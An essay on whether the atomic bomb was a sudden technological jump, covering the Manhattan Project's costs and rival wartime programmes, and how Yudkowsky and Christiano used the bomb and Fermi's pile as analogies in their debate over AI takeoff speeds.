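The number of aircraft per city, a good measure of that change, fell from about 210 to one at Hiroshima, not counting two B-29s that flew alongside to take measurements and photographs. Against a defended country the gain would have been smaller. On the Air Forces' assumptions, a city that needed three bombs would have needed about six bombers, plus escorts and decoys, though a conventional raid would have suffered losses too. Bombing changed so quickly during the war that there is no long, steady trend to compare this with. Even if the damage one bomber could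 do had been doubling every two years, a factor of 210 would amount to about fifteen years of progress, a moderate discontinuity in AI Impacts' terms. If it had been doubling every ten years, the jump would amount to over seventy years.

Time per target gives a different answer for 1945. The raid on Tokyo took one night. In July 1945 American bombers dropped 42,700 tons on Japan, enough to do twenty times the damage of Hiroshima. Three atomic bombs a month would have added about 15% to that, and the Air Forces planned to reach 115,000 tons a month. An air force that wanted to destroy as many cities as possible in the autumn of 1945 would have relied on incendiaries.

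That changed as the stockpile grew. The table converts the arsenal into bombs of 20 kilotons, first by energy and then by area on the two-thirds rule, using each year's average yield. (Because yields varied, the area figures are slightly too high.)

| Year | Weapons | Equivalent 20-kiloton bombs, by energy | Equivalent 20-kiloton bombs, by area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1948 | 50 | 63 | 58 |
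| 1950 | 299 | 480 | 410 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 3,600 | 2,500 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 144,000 | 37,000 |

If each 20-kiloton bomb did as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb, the whole arsenal of 1948 matched about one month of the conventional bombing planned for late 1945. The arsenal of 1950 matched some 860,000 tons of ordinary bombs, more than the 656,400 tons that Allied aircraft dropped in the entire Pacific war. The area the arsenal could destroy doubled about every nine months between 1946 and 1955. The hydrogen bomb accounts for much of the growth at the end of that period, although its contribution is only a quarter of what it would be if measured by yield, because the area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its yield.

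The means of delivery took just as long to build. The B-29 carried a single bomb, and the Air Force went on to buy 385 B-36s, 2,041 B-47s and 744 B-52s (Norris, 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*). The B-36 could reach any part of the Soviet Union from Alaska, so the United States no longer depended on bases near the target. The number of weapons did not peak until 1967, at 31,255 (Department of Energy, 2024). The damage that one aircraft, or one ton of cargo, could do jumped in August 1945, but the ability to destroy a large country quickly took most of the following decade to build. By then, the Soviet Union had the bomb as well.

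## The Manhattan Project: concentrated state spending

The American arsenal took most of a decade to build up, but the first bombs came less than three years after the government committed to making them. Toby Ord's study, the source of the programme's cost in the comparison with firebombing, also examines how that was possible. The United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all tried to develop an atomic bomb during the war. They started from the same published discovery, but only the United States finished before the war ended, so Ord can compare their attempts to see which obstacles were hardest.

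### What a country needed

Ord draws the project as a diagram of prerequisites. He stacks prerequisites vertically if a country needed all of them and sets them side by side if any one would do. At the top level, a country needed two scientific ideas (fission and the chain reaction), a major political commitment, and a bomb made from either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and plutonium forms when natural uranium spends time in a reactor.

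The uranium bomb required natural uranium, a way to separate out the uranium-235, and a fairly simple weapon design. Centrifuges, electromagnets, or gas diffusion could each, in principle, do all of the separation. The plutonium bomb required natural uranium, a reactor that used graphite or heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) to slow its neutrons, a chemical plant, and a much harder weapon design. The diagram therefore contains five complete paths, three through uranium-235 and two through plutonium. A country that failed on one path could still succeed on another, but every path needed the two ideas, natural uranium, and political commitment.

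Ord grades each part's difficulty by how long it took, how many programmes failed at it and the details of the case. Almost any major power could complete an easy part in under a year, while some failed at a medium one or took years over it. A hard part needed about a year of concerted effort by the best people in the world. An extreme one needed many years of worldwide research, or the largest industrial project undertaken until then.

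| Part | Who needed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission | Everyone | Scientists split uranium from 1934 without realising it until December 1938 |
| Idea of a chain reaction | Everyone | Obvious within about a week of the news of fission |
| Major political commitment | Everyone | Only the United States made one during the war |
| Natural uranium | Everyone | Short in Japan and the Soviet Union |
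| Separation of uranium-235 | Uranium path | Took more than half of the American budget |
| Working reactor | Plutonium path | British and German physicists wrongly ruled out graphite |
| Plutonium bomb design | Plutonium path | Exceptionally difficult, and probably impossible in time without a few key experts |

Ord also distinguishes insight, the sudden progress that a few very talented people can make, from grind, the steady progress that a government can buy with money and less skilled labour. The budget understates the value of insight, since all the scientific work made up only about 8% of the total. No government could have produced many more first-rate physicists, at any price, in the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb.

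### What stopped the others

Germany had an early lead. Its officials held a secret meeting on fission in April 1939, and the war office started a project immediately afterwards. German physicists worked out in July 1940 that plutonium could power a bomb. In April 1942 their test reactor gave off more neutrons than they put into it, three months before an American one did.

The Germans then fell behind for several reasons. An incorrect measurement had persuaded them that graphite would not work, so they depended on heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway, which the Allies sabotaged repeatedly. They also used an inefficient reactor layout until February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. Half of the German nuclear physicists whose work other scientists had cited before 1933 had emigrated, and some were working for the Allies.

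The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, gives less weight to these scientific errors than to the fact that Germany never came close to turning its laboratory work into industrial production. Money was not the obstacle, since Ord reports that Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. The two explanations are connected, however. After the war, the leading German physicist, Werner Heisenberg, recognised that the neutron result of 1942 could have justified a much larger programme, but the physicists had not made that case at the time.

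Japan's programme grew quickly to about 100 researchers in 1941, but it was short of uranium. The Soviet Union had an official programme from 1939 but gave it low priority after the German invasion of 1941. When it resumed in 1943, it had about 20 scientists, 30 support staff and a couple of tons of uranium. Soviet physicists had also concluded that no reactor could work with natural uranium, because they had considered only one way of arranging the uranium. They corrected this mistake after spies reported that the British and Americans were building reactors that used natural uranium.

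Britain was ahead of the United States on theory in 1941. Its scientists had worked out why the kind of uranium bomb the Americans were considering would fizzle, and how to avoid this. But Britain was under air attack and had little industry to spare for enormous new factories, and from 1943 many of its atomic scientists went to work on the American project.

The United States could easily have joined this list. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history, traces the American bomb to October 1939, when President Roosevelt approved research on uranium because he would not risk Hitler alone having such a weapon. Ord is much less impressed by that decision, and writes that a badly run committee with few resources handled the work for the next three years. When the British sent the MAUD report, which concluded that a bomb was practicable, the committee's head filed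 it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and the American physicists he spoke to then pressed for a much larger effort. Ord thinks that individuals like Oliphant may have changed the date of the bomb by a year or more.

He dates the major commitment to September 1942, when General Groves took charge and the project received the highest priority for materials.

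### The money and the labour

The American government spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before that date and $1.8 billion in the three years after it, about 120 times as much. In June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, nearly one in every thousand Americans. Working conditions were bad and many people left, so around 500,000 worked on it at some point. About two-thirds of the labour went into construction.

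Ord gives two figures for the project's peak annual spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), about 0.05% in one passage and about 0.4% in another. The second is right. Ord's total is $1.83 billion, of which 51%, or about $930 million, was spent in 1944. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, which reproduces the official American series, gives $224.4 billion for that year, so the share was 0.42%. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a report for Congress, also arrives at 0.4% of GDP, and at 1% of federal spending.

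A two-thousandth of GDP would have been only $112 million for all of 1944. The project spent an average of $78 million a month that year, and perhaps more than $100 million in its busiest months, so the two-thousandth figure may come from dividing one month's spending by a full year's GDP.

The entire programme cost about 0.8% of one year's GDP. That was a great deal for a single unproven weapon, but it equalled only nine days of American war spending. Tanks and clothing for the forces each cost the country about three times as much.

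Wellerstein reproduces the project's accounts to the end of 1945, which divide most of the money between plant (mainly construction, he supposes) and operations.

| Part of the project | Cost | Share of total | Share of that cost spent on plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three uranium separation plants | $1,005 million | 53% | 77% |
| Headquarters and utilities at the same site | $156 million | 8% | 65% |
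| Plutonium production at Hanford | $390 million | 21% | 87% |
| Raw materials | $103 million | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory | $74 million | 4% | 50% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% | 91% |
| Everything else | $91 million | 5% | 55% |
| Total | $1,890 million | 100% | 73% |

Ord writes that separating uranium took about 60% of the budget, but his table gives 60% for everything at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site of the separation plants. The plants themselves took a little over half of the budget. His 60% is about right if the cost of separation includes the site's headquarters, housing and power supply, which is reasonable because nearly everything there served the plants.

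Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's spending. Wellerstein argues that retelling the project as a scientific adventure leaves out most of it. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no atomic bomb without scientists, but also none "if there had been only scientists."

### Two paths at once

The project's managers saved time by pursuing several methods at once. They built electromagnetic and gas diffusion plants for uranium, reactors for plutonium, and heavy-water plants in case graphite failed. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent the electromagnetic plant about 15,000 tons of silver for its wiring. Late in the war, the managers found that each separation method worked best at a different stage of enrichment, so they ran the methods in series, which made enrichment much more efficient.

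The uranium and plutonium bombs shared almost nothing beyond their raw material, but they were ready at nearly the same time. The Air Forces dropped them three days apart, a difference Ord calculates as less than 1% after three years of work. The plutonium design was ready by 16 July, when it was tested in New Mexico, and the separation plants finished shipping enough uranium for one bomb on 17 July. Ord attributes the close finish partly to chance and partly to good timetabling, since the managers could put more money into whichever path was falling behind.

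This haste was expensive. Ord estimates that the uranium path cost about three times as much as the plutonium path and produced fewer bombs. The Americans also gave up on centrifuges during the war because of practical difficulties. Small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union later solved these without any new science, and centrifuges became about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. A government with ten more years could probably have built a bomb for a small fraction of the cost.

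But the managers of 1942 could not know which path would fail. Plutonium turned out to need a far more difficult weapon than they had expected, and Ord suggests they might have abandoned it if they had foreseen this. In hindsight plutonium was the better value, but relying on it alone would have been risky.

### Was one component missing?

Some people explain sudden inventions by the arrival of a single missing component that makes everything else work. For the bomb, the best candidate is the discovery of fission. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau did so in 1934, but neither knew of a material that would sustain one. According to Ord, nobody else seems to have thought of it before 1939. Fermi, Oppenheimer and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie each saw the possibility within about a week of the news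 of fission.

Physicists could also have found fission years earlier. *Richard Rhodes*, Patel's interview with the historian who wrote *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, includes the story of the physicist Luis Alvarez, who read about fission while having his hair cut. He ran to his laboratory with the haircut half done and reproduced the reaction using equipment already on his shelves.

The discovery of fission made the effort possible, but it did not lead to a better explosive for another six and a half years. In that time, the slowest part of the work was usually producing uranium-235 or plutonium. *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (Wellerstein, 2025) lists the uranium shipments from Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, compiled from a once-secret official history. The table gives the running total as a multiple of the amount in the Hiroshima bomb.

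| Date | Uranium shipped so far, in bombs | Complete bombs it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 1944 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 4 March 1945 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 20 May 1945 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 17 July 1945 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 9 September 1945 | 1.63 | 1 |
| 2 December 1945 | 3.19 | 3 |
| 29 December 1946 | 17.08 | 17 |

The uranium accumulated gradually. The stock grew tenfold between October and early March and a further two and a half times by mid-July, but there was not enough for a bomb until July. In March the United States had two-fifths of the material for a weapon but no working weapon, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass. The Hiroshima design used more than the minimum, so the engineers' choices also affected the date. Anyone with access to the shipping records could have predicted months ahead when there would be enough for a bomb by extending the curve, as Fermi did to predict when his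 pile would start.

The uranium bomb had to wait for its material, but the plutonium arrived before the rest of its device was ready. By Wellerstein's reading of an official graph, enough plutonium for one bomb had reached Los Alamos by about the end of May, nearly seven weeks before the test.

No single component was therefore enough to produce the bomb. A product that needs several parts appears when the last one is ready, however gradually people worked on the others.

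### Engineering or physics?

Some also argue that physics gets too much of the credit for how suddenly the bomb appeared. The first version of an important invention is usually almost useless. The first lasers, for example, had at least as great an advantage over other light sources as the bomb had over TNT, but they did little that anyone needed. Improving a laser was cheap, so its inventors had no reason to make the first one practical. The bomb's builders had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials, so they solved the practical problems before they had demonstrated the basic principle. Without those constraints, they would probably have started with a device too large and heavy for any aircraft to carry. On this account, the bomb seemed to arrive suddenly because a huge amount of engineering and production came before the first one.

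Critical mass and the scarcity of fissile material ruled out a feeble first bomb. The Hiroshima weapon was a crude, heavy and wasteful prototype, yet it was far more powerful than any conventional bomb. Engineers later needed a great deal of research to make nuclear weapons weak enough to compare with conventional ones.

Both sides of the debate over whether the atomic bomb was a sudden jump are partly right, because they use different measures. The first bomb was usable because of its engineering. The United States used the uranium bomb in war without testing it, because a test would have consumed the whole stock of enriched uranium, and Wellerstein estimates that Oak Ridge would not have supplied enough for a second bomb until mid-September 1945.

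But a clumsy first device would still have broken the record for energy per kilogram. A 20-kiloton device would have beaten the best chemical explosive even if it had weighed 10,000 tons. The first full test of a hydrogen bomb, in 1952, shows what such a device might have looked like. The apparatus weighed more than 70 tons and was useless as a weapon, but it released over 100,000 times as much energy as its own weight of TNT. With a slower programme, energy per kilogram would have jumped when an immovable machine was tested, and the damage one bomber could do would have jumped a few years later.

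### A project without a market

A company usually pays for a product in stages. It sells a weak version, or persuades investors that it soon will, and spends the money on a better one. Competitors see the weak version and copy or improve it, so progress happens in public and in small steps. Very little of this could happen with the bomb. Two-fifths of the uranium needed for a bomb had no buyers outside the project, and no firm could enter the business with a bomb slightly better than TNT. Private companies did build and run the factories, but as contractors for the government, which was the only customer and wanted only the bomb.

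The government also accepted costs that would have alarmed most investors. According to Stine, the original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting the sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque, although by Groves's account they still knew nothing about the project.

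Ord compares the decision to an auction in which every bidder pays and only a large enough bid wins anything. A government had to choose how much to commit without knowing whether the price was millions or billions, or whether a bomb would take years or decades. If it committed too little, it lost the money and got no bomb. This risk made governments hesitate, which explains why the United States committed after receiving a far too optimistic forecast from Britain. A company would have faced the same uncertainty with much less money and no war to justify the risk.

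Stine's comparison with energy research suggests that government technology programs have more difficulty when their products must sell in a market, which the Manhattan Project's did not. Between 1974 and 2008 the United States spent about $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on energy technology, over five times what it had spent on the Manhattan Project, but most observers consider the results less successful. In 1980 Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large plants that industry thought too risky. It closed in 1986, after oil prices had fallen and its products no longer looked worth making.

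However, the energy programme also differed from the Manhattan Project in having multiple, sometimes conflicting goals, and its spending peaked at only 0.1% of GDP. The comparison suggests that having the government as the customer made a sudden result easier, but it can't show how much easier.

The wartime deadline mattered at least as much. Rhodes told Patel that the bomb was essentially inevitable even without the Second World War, but would have come more slowly, because fear of a German bomb had set the pace. Every country with the necessary industry began to consider a bomb once it heard about fission. With less hurry, governments might have tried one method at a time and waited for cheaper ones, and several countries might have built their first bombs at about the same time.

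### Physics, spending and secrecy

The possible causes of the jump are the physics of fission, the surge in spending, and secrecy. We can partly separate them because other countries later built bombs with different budgets and degrees of secrecy.

Physics explains the size of the jump. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Each of these bombs released roughly 20 kilotons or more, so no country started with one only slightly better than TNT. The tests are not fully independent evidence, since the Soviet bomb was a copy of the American one and every later government knew what had worked. Still, if a powerful first bomb had required a spending surge, the countries that took fifteen or twenty years should have produced some weak ones on the way. But physics does not explain when the jump happened or which country built the bomb first.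 All five powers knew in 1939 that uranium could split, but only the United States had a bomb by 1945.

Spending explains the date of the first bomb much better than it explains the size of the jump. The clearest comparison is within the United States, which made slow progress on $15 million and then, with many of the same scientists, finished in under three years on $1.8 billion. The surge had almost no effect on the size of the discontinuity as AI Impacts measures it. A first bomb twenty years later would have been about 6,780 years ahead of the old trend instead of 6,800. The surge gave the United States a lead over its rivals and gave everyone else less time to prepare.

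Money alone does not produce such a jump. The Apollo programme also reached 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, and by Stine's figures it cost more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project. Its rockets were much larger than earlier ones, but they burned chemical fuels, and no budget could have made those fuels thousands of times more energetic.

Secrecy affected who saw the bomb coming more than it affected the technology. Scientists published the discovery of fission, the measurements that made a chain reaction plausible, and the creation of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. In 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that the United States was working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals. The American government released a public report on the project three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It cut one sentence about a problem with reactors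 from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the editions learned that the problem was important.

Secrecy may have slowed Germany a little. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish the finding that graphite worked as a moderator, which probably left the Germans dependent on heavy water. But Soviet physicists published a correct measurement of graphite in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently never noticed it. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most valuable secret, that a bomb was feasible. Stalin had known about the American project for years, but he greatly expanded his own only after the bombing.

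Soviet espionage is the best evidence of how much information alone could help a bomb programme. A spy in London sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists were reading it. Others reported in 1943 that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb, and by October 1945 Moscow had a very detailed description of the Nagasaki weapon. One Soviet estimate put the total material at 10,000 typewritten pages. Ord reports that historians often credit the spies with saving the Soviet programme one or two years.

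The Soviet Union nevertheless took four years from expanding its bomb programme in August 1945 to its first test, over a year longer than the United States had taken from Groves's appointment. It was recovering from a devastating war and had little uranium, though stocks seized in Germany brought its first reactor forward by about a year. Spies had supplied much of the insight, but the Soviet state still had to provide the factories, reactors and mines. The gap narrowed once both countries had large programmes. By Ord's dates, the Soviet Union was one year behind the United States in both testing a bomb that used fusion and building an intercontinental missile, although most of the Soviet bomb's energy still came from fission.

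Ord expects AI developers to keep secrets no better than Los Alamos, which was heavily guarded but lost its main ideas to spies within two months to two years. If so, a leading group could not plan to build very capable AI first and work on safety afterwards, because its rivals would be close behind. The Soviet case supports him on the leaks, but the American lead lasted longer than he suggests. The Soviet Union had the design of the Nagasaki bomb within months but needed almost four more years to build one. A leak would quickly end an AI developer's lead only if its rivals already had most of the computers and other equipment needed to use the stolen ideas.

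## How the two sides of the AI debate used the bomb

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that the atomic bomb was a sudden jump in explosive power, but they disagree about whether AI has anything similar to what caused it. The bomb and the physics behind it appear in several arguments, some much stronger than others.

### Self-improvement as a chain reaction

Yudkowsky's oldest nuclear comparison is with Fermi's pile, not a weapon. As Grace explains it, adding intelligence to an AI might do little until the AI reaches its own critical mass, when it can find improvements to itself and each one helps it find more. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement.

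Yudkowsky argues that steady human progress could lead to explosive growth in AI capability. He assumes that one improvement to an AI can lead to others, and that the average number each one leads to, which corresponds to k, rises smoothly as the AI becomes more capable. He also assumes that once this number passes 1, improvements multiply without human help, and that a machine gets through each cycle much faster than human researchers do.

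Eliezer Yudkowsky was already using the comparison in 2008, in a chapter of a book about global catastrophes. He pointed out that Fermi's team had not suddenly added a lot of material when the pile crossed its threshold. He suggested that an AI might cross a similar threshold if the average number of further improvements triggered by each improvement rose from 0.9994 to 1.0006. The second figure matches the Chicago pile's k, the average number of further fissions caused by each fission.

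Robin Hanson disagreed with him in their debate that year. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected AI to resemble the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which many technologies improved over decades or centuries and each made others possible. Gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, but there was no single moment when industrialisation happened. On this view, improvements do set off other improvements, but they do so across the whole economy, so it is hard for one machine to get far ahead of everything else. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has argued with Hanson about this for years, thinks progress is less even than that. Based on data on firms and inventions, he expects leaders in new technology to be months to a few years ahead, often with one firm clearly dominant. The four-year American lead in atomic weapons was around the top of that range.

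Yudkowsky announced a longer treatment, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, in April 2013, according to *AI Takeoff*, an index of writing on the subject. In one passage he disputes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's expectation that the density of transistors on chips would keep doubling at its historical pace of about every 18 months even after superhuman AI existed. Yudkowsky imagined chip designers who think a million times as fast as people, and so do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. By a naive calculation, their next doubling would take 47 seconds. Astral Codex Ten notes that at such speeds other inputs would limit the pace of progress.

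This is a good reason to doubt that an old growth rate would continue after a change in who does the work. But it isn't a reason to expect a threshold, because designers who think twice as fast would presumably come first, and their doubling would take nine months.

### What the pile implies for AI

Christiano answered the chain-reaction argument in 2018 by writing that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it, and will already speed up research. In 2021 Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't work like that, even in simple models, because there is "a very huge gap in output behavior" between a multiplication factor k of 0.999 and one of 1.001. He also argued that people took about ten thousand years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time on the scale of evolution.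 He therefore expected AI to go from mediocre to great at self-improvement in a month, or possibly an hour.

Let k be the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. Progress fades if k is 0.999 and grows if k is 1.001, but the difference takes many cycles to become large. At a k of 1.001, the number of improvements would double every 693 cycles. That is 13 years if a cycle takes a week, about two years if it takes a day, and 29 days if it takes an hour. A fast explosion therefore needs very short cycles or a k well above 1, in addition to a threshold at k = 1.

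The behavior of a pile below the threshold supports Christiano. A pile with k under 1 still multiplies the stray neutrons it receives, and in the AI version the work of human researchers corresponds to those neutrons. An AI at Yudkowsky's lower figure, 0.999, would eventually multiply the output of AI research a thousandfold, the sort of upheaval that the gradual view expects before k reaches 1. Yudkowsky can avoid this conclusion only if k rises through the last stretch faster than the chains can run their course. That is possible, for example if one new idea raised k sharply, but it is an additional assumption. Fermi's team, by contrast, raised k a little at a time and watched the neutron counts climb for weeks.

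In the pile, k also stayed where the last control rod left it, whereas a self-improving AI might get better at improving itself or run out of easy improvements. Astral Codex Ten calls the talk of criticality confusing for a related reason. AI has no equivalent of lost neutrons, so any AI that can consistently improve itself is critical in some sense, and the important question is whether breakthroughs speed up or slow down. In the blog's example, Elon Musk is an immortal with a computer for a brain who tinkers with his own algorithms and, after a year, finds a way to raise his IQ by a point. The next breakthrough could take longer, because he has used up the easiest one, or less time, because he is slightly cleverer.

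The table shows what happens if the first breakthrough takes a year and each later one takes a fixed percentage more or less time than the one before.

| Each breakthrough takes | First 10 | First 100 | First 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 6.5 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 1% less | 9.6 years | 63 years | 100 years |
| 1% more | 10.5 years | 170 years | 2.1 million years |

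This model does have a threshold. If the interval between breakthroughs shrinks by even a slight percentage each time, all of them happen within a limited time, but if it grows, they continue forever at a slowing pace. Yudkowsky is right that a tiny difference decides the outcome. Over the first ten breakthroughs, it is hard to tell whether the interval is shrinking or growing by 1% each time. The fastest case does give a warning, because the interval falls from twelve months to less than five by the tenth breakthrough. Someone who timed the breakthroughs could extend the curve, as Fermi did with his neutron counts, provided that people agreed on what to count.

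When he talked with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Christiano proposed measuring how long a given AI would take to "foom", the field's slang for improving itself explosively without human help. He guessed that this time halves every year. An AI that needed two hours would then come 13 years after one that needed two years, so the slower AI would have finished long before the faster one existed. The time is infinite for an AI too weak to foom, and Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who took part, thought the two men disagreed about how long it would be when it first became finite. She took Yudkowsky to expect a small number and Christiano a large one. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main disagreement.

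The pile also supports Christiano on this point. Just above the threshold, a pile's output takes an extremely long time to double, and the doubling time shortens as k rises. A pile could go straight from never doubling its output to doubling it in two hours only if k jumped.

### The slightly worse version

Christiano's argument in *Takeoff speeds* rests on the claim that before anyone builds a powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one. When he posted a summary on LessWrong in February 2018, he added that this reasoning has a great historical record, "with nuclear weapons the biggest exception". He wrote that he would be pretty persuaded if the arguments for a jump in AI were anywhere near as strong as those for a jump in explosives.

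He listed the arguments for a jump in AI that he had come across and replied briefly to each. Four of the arguments have a rough counterpart in the story of the bomb.

| Argument for a jump in AI | Nearest counterpart | Christiano's reply |
|---|---|---|
| AI depends on a missing insight | Discovery of fission | He sees no reason to expect one |
| AI improves radically once it is general enough | Critical mass | AI will pass that point well before it transforms anything |
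| AI will improve itself | Chain reaction | A worse AI will improve itself more slowly |
| The finished AI will spread faster than earlier ones | One aircraft replacing a fleet | A worse AI will spread at an intermediate speed |

*The abruptness of nuclear weapons* treats the bomb as an exception to gradual technological progress because physics ruled out a cheap, weak version.

A gradualist could have used Christiano's conditions to list the bomb as an exception six years before anyone built one, because physicists knew about the energy gap and the need for a critical mass by the middle of 1939. The conditions therefore avoid the problem Yudkowsky raised when he compared gradualism to the claim that a coin always comes up heads on "Heady" occasions, where the method of picking out those occasions may include checking how the coin landed. Recent AI systems don't qualify as exceptions, because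 cheap, weak versions of them exist. A developer that trains a model with a tenth of the computing power pays roughly a tenth of the price and gets a model that works somewhat worse. But a gradualist can't use the conditions to anticipate a jump from a method that nobody has thought of yet, just as a gradualist in 1930 had no grounds to exempt explosives.

### The exchanges of 2021

Yudkowsky's side took more than three years to answer in detail. In the LessWrong thread *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, a commenter warned readers not to mistake the silence of Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares for agreement, and explained that their views had many parts to set out.

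On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay in a chat. He accepted that there is always a precursor. Before Fermi's pile became critical, he said, there had been an almost critical pile "one hour earlier." People had built other nuclear systems by then, but these had produced little net power. He expected that whatever happened with AI, somebody would be able to look back and point to earlier systems that had foreshadowed the last one.

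He objected that similar technology does not imply similar impact. A precursor with 95% of the technology, he argued, often has less than 10% of the effect. No company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin handled a tenth as many transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but do not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Astral Codex Ten reports that he made the same argument about the bomb, saying that a country either has a nuclear bomb or doesn't, and no slightly worse bomb comes first as a warning.

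The Manhattan Project's records support him, since in March 1945 the United States had two-fifths of the uranium it needed for a weapon and no weapon. The example refutes a universal rule that worse versions come first. But Christiano had claimed only that they come first for most things, so the number of exceptions matters more than how striking they are.

When the two men talked directly a week later, Christiano said that he was comparing AI to early computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, cars or solar panels, while Yudkowsky was comparing it to nuclear weapons. Christiano considered the bomb the most extreme plausible case, in which someone could spend the equivalent of $100 billion for a chance at a decisive strategic advantage. He asked for another example of a technology with a similarly sudden impact.

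Yudkowsky answered that one could as easily point to the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. He asked whether Christiano would also dismiss the atomic bomb, since it arguably had not changed the outcome of the war and some graph would surely make it look like business as usual, especially one that showed destruction per dollar for the whole industry. Christiano replied that the bomb was closer to a sudden jump than almost anything else, but still not nearly as close as what Yudkowsky expected from AI. He said the bomb had taken years and tens of billions of dollars to build, and would have needed a few more years and tens of billions more to become a significant improvement in destruction per dollar.

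The bomb's costs fit that description reasonably well. Yudkowsky is right that such a graph exists, but nobody has to accept it as the only one, because the damage a single aircraft could do still jumped in a day.

Yudkowsky gave less weight to the bomb as a model than Christiano assumed. He said he expected AGI to be different from earlier technologies, and that if it were just like coal or nuclear weapons, he would not worry about it more than about those. He also said he does not rely much on comparisons. On this view, the bomb shows only that the world permits jumps. Christiano would have been content with that, but he wanted a prediction about how AI would look different before the end, and said Yudkowsky did not seem to have one for the near future.

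The two sides' probability estimates were closer than their argument suggests. Christiano put the chance of an abrupt takeoff, by his own test, at nearly one in three, and the chance of the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagines at perhaps 10% to 20%.

### Go, and whether money prevents jumps

The best AI example of a jump in these exchanges was AlphaGo, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind that beat one of the world's strongest Go players in 2016. Christiano estimated the size of the jump, and his figures allow the same calculation that AI Impacts used for explosives. Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs had gained about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, a rating system also used in chess. DeepMind rated AlphaGo's 2017 successor about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so the program was 11 years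 ahead. Part of the gain came from more powerful hardware, and the rating method exaggerates differences at the top. Christiano's final guess was still about ten years, the point at which AI Impacts starts to call a jump moderate.

Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen, in hindsight, a scale that made the jump look small. Christiano replied that the graph he was using dated from 2014. He also conceded that his first estimate of five years had been too low.

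He thought the jump happened because very few people had worked on Go programs before a large laboratory put far more engineering into one than anyone had. Chess programs, which had attracted steady work, improved fairly smoothly. When a field has little money in it, someone who invests a lot can leap ahead. He expected AI to have attracted hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars by the time it can transform the world, and therefore to produce far fewer jumps like AlphaGo.

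The bomb fits part of this account. Spending on it rose about 120-fold once the government committed itself, and rapid progress followed. Christiano at first thought it no coincidence that the bomb came from a country that was practically outspending the rest of the world on weapons. He then corrected himself. The United States had about 35% of the world's munitions spending, and the Manhattan Project was only a couple of per cent of that. A small part of a very large budget therefore produced the largest jump on record, in a field where armies had been paying for better explosives for centuries. Their money had gone into chemical explosives, which could not be made a hundred times stronger than TNT at any level of spending. Heavy investment removes jumps that come from neglect, but not those that come from gaps in what is physically possible.

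In his fuller account, Christiano says a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one. In a big field, investors notice it and put money into it while it is still behind, so there is plenty of data on both technologies before the new one overtakes. He gave solar power, digital computers and deep learning (the method behind today's AI) as examples. Nuclear explosives had no such period, since no nuclear bomb was ever worse than TNT for its weight.

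After MIRI published the exchanges, a critic of Christiano's approach imagined a universe in which the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the world. The critic argued that it would be strange for people there to conclude that the collider must be safe because it cost too small a share of world output. Christiano answered that he was predicting fairly steady growth in AI's performance, and was not claiming that AI is safe or that its risks will emerge gradually.

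### Physics against base rates

Rob Bensinger of MIRI had made a related point in the chat a few days after Christiano and Yudkowsky talked, and Rohin Shah had answered him. Bensinger argued that the effect of a new device depends on how the device works, regardless of whether people find the result impressive. He concluded that the disappointing early history of steam engines and telescopes tells us almost nothing about how powerful the first AGI will be.

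Bensinger imagined an alien who visits Earth in 1800 and reports that totally new physics will let people build bombs that can at least level cities. He asked how likely the first such bomb would be to ignite the atmosphere or otherwise destroy the Earth. He thought the history of boat and building sizes was negligible evidence on this question, and that even a little uncertain reasoning about the physics would be worth more.

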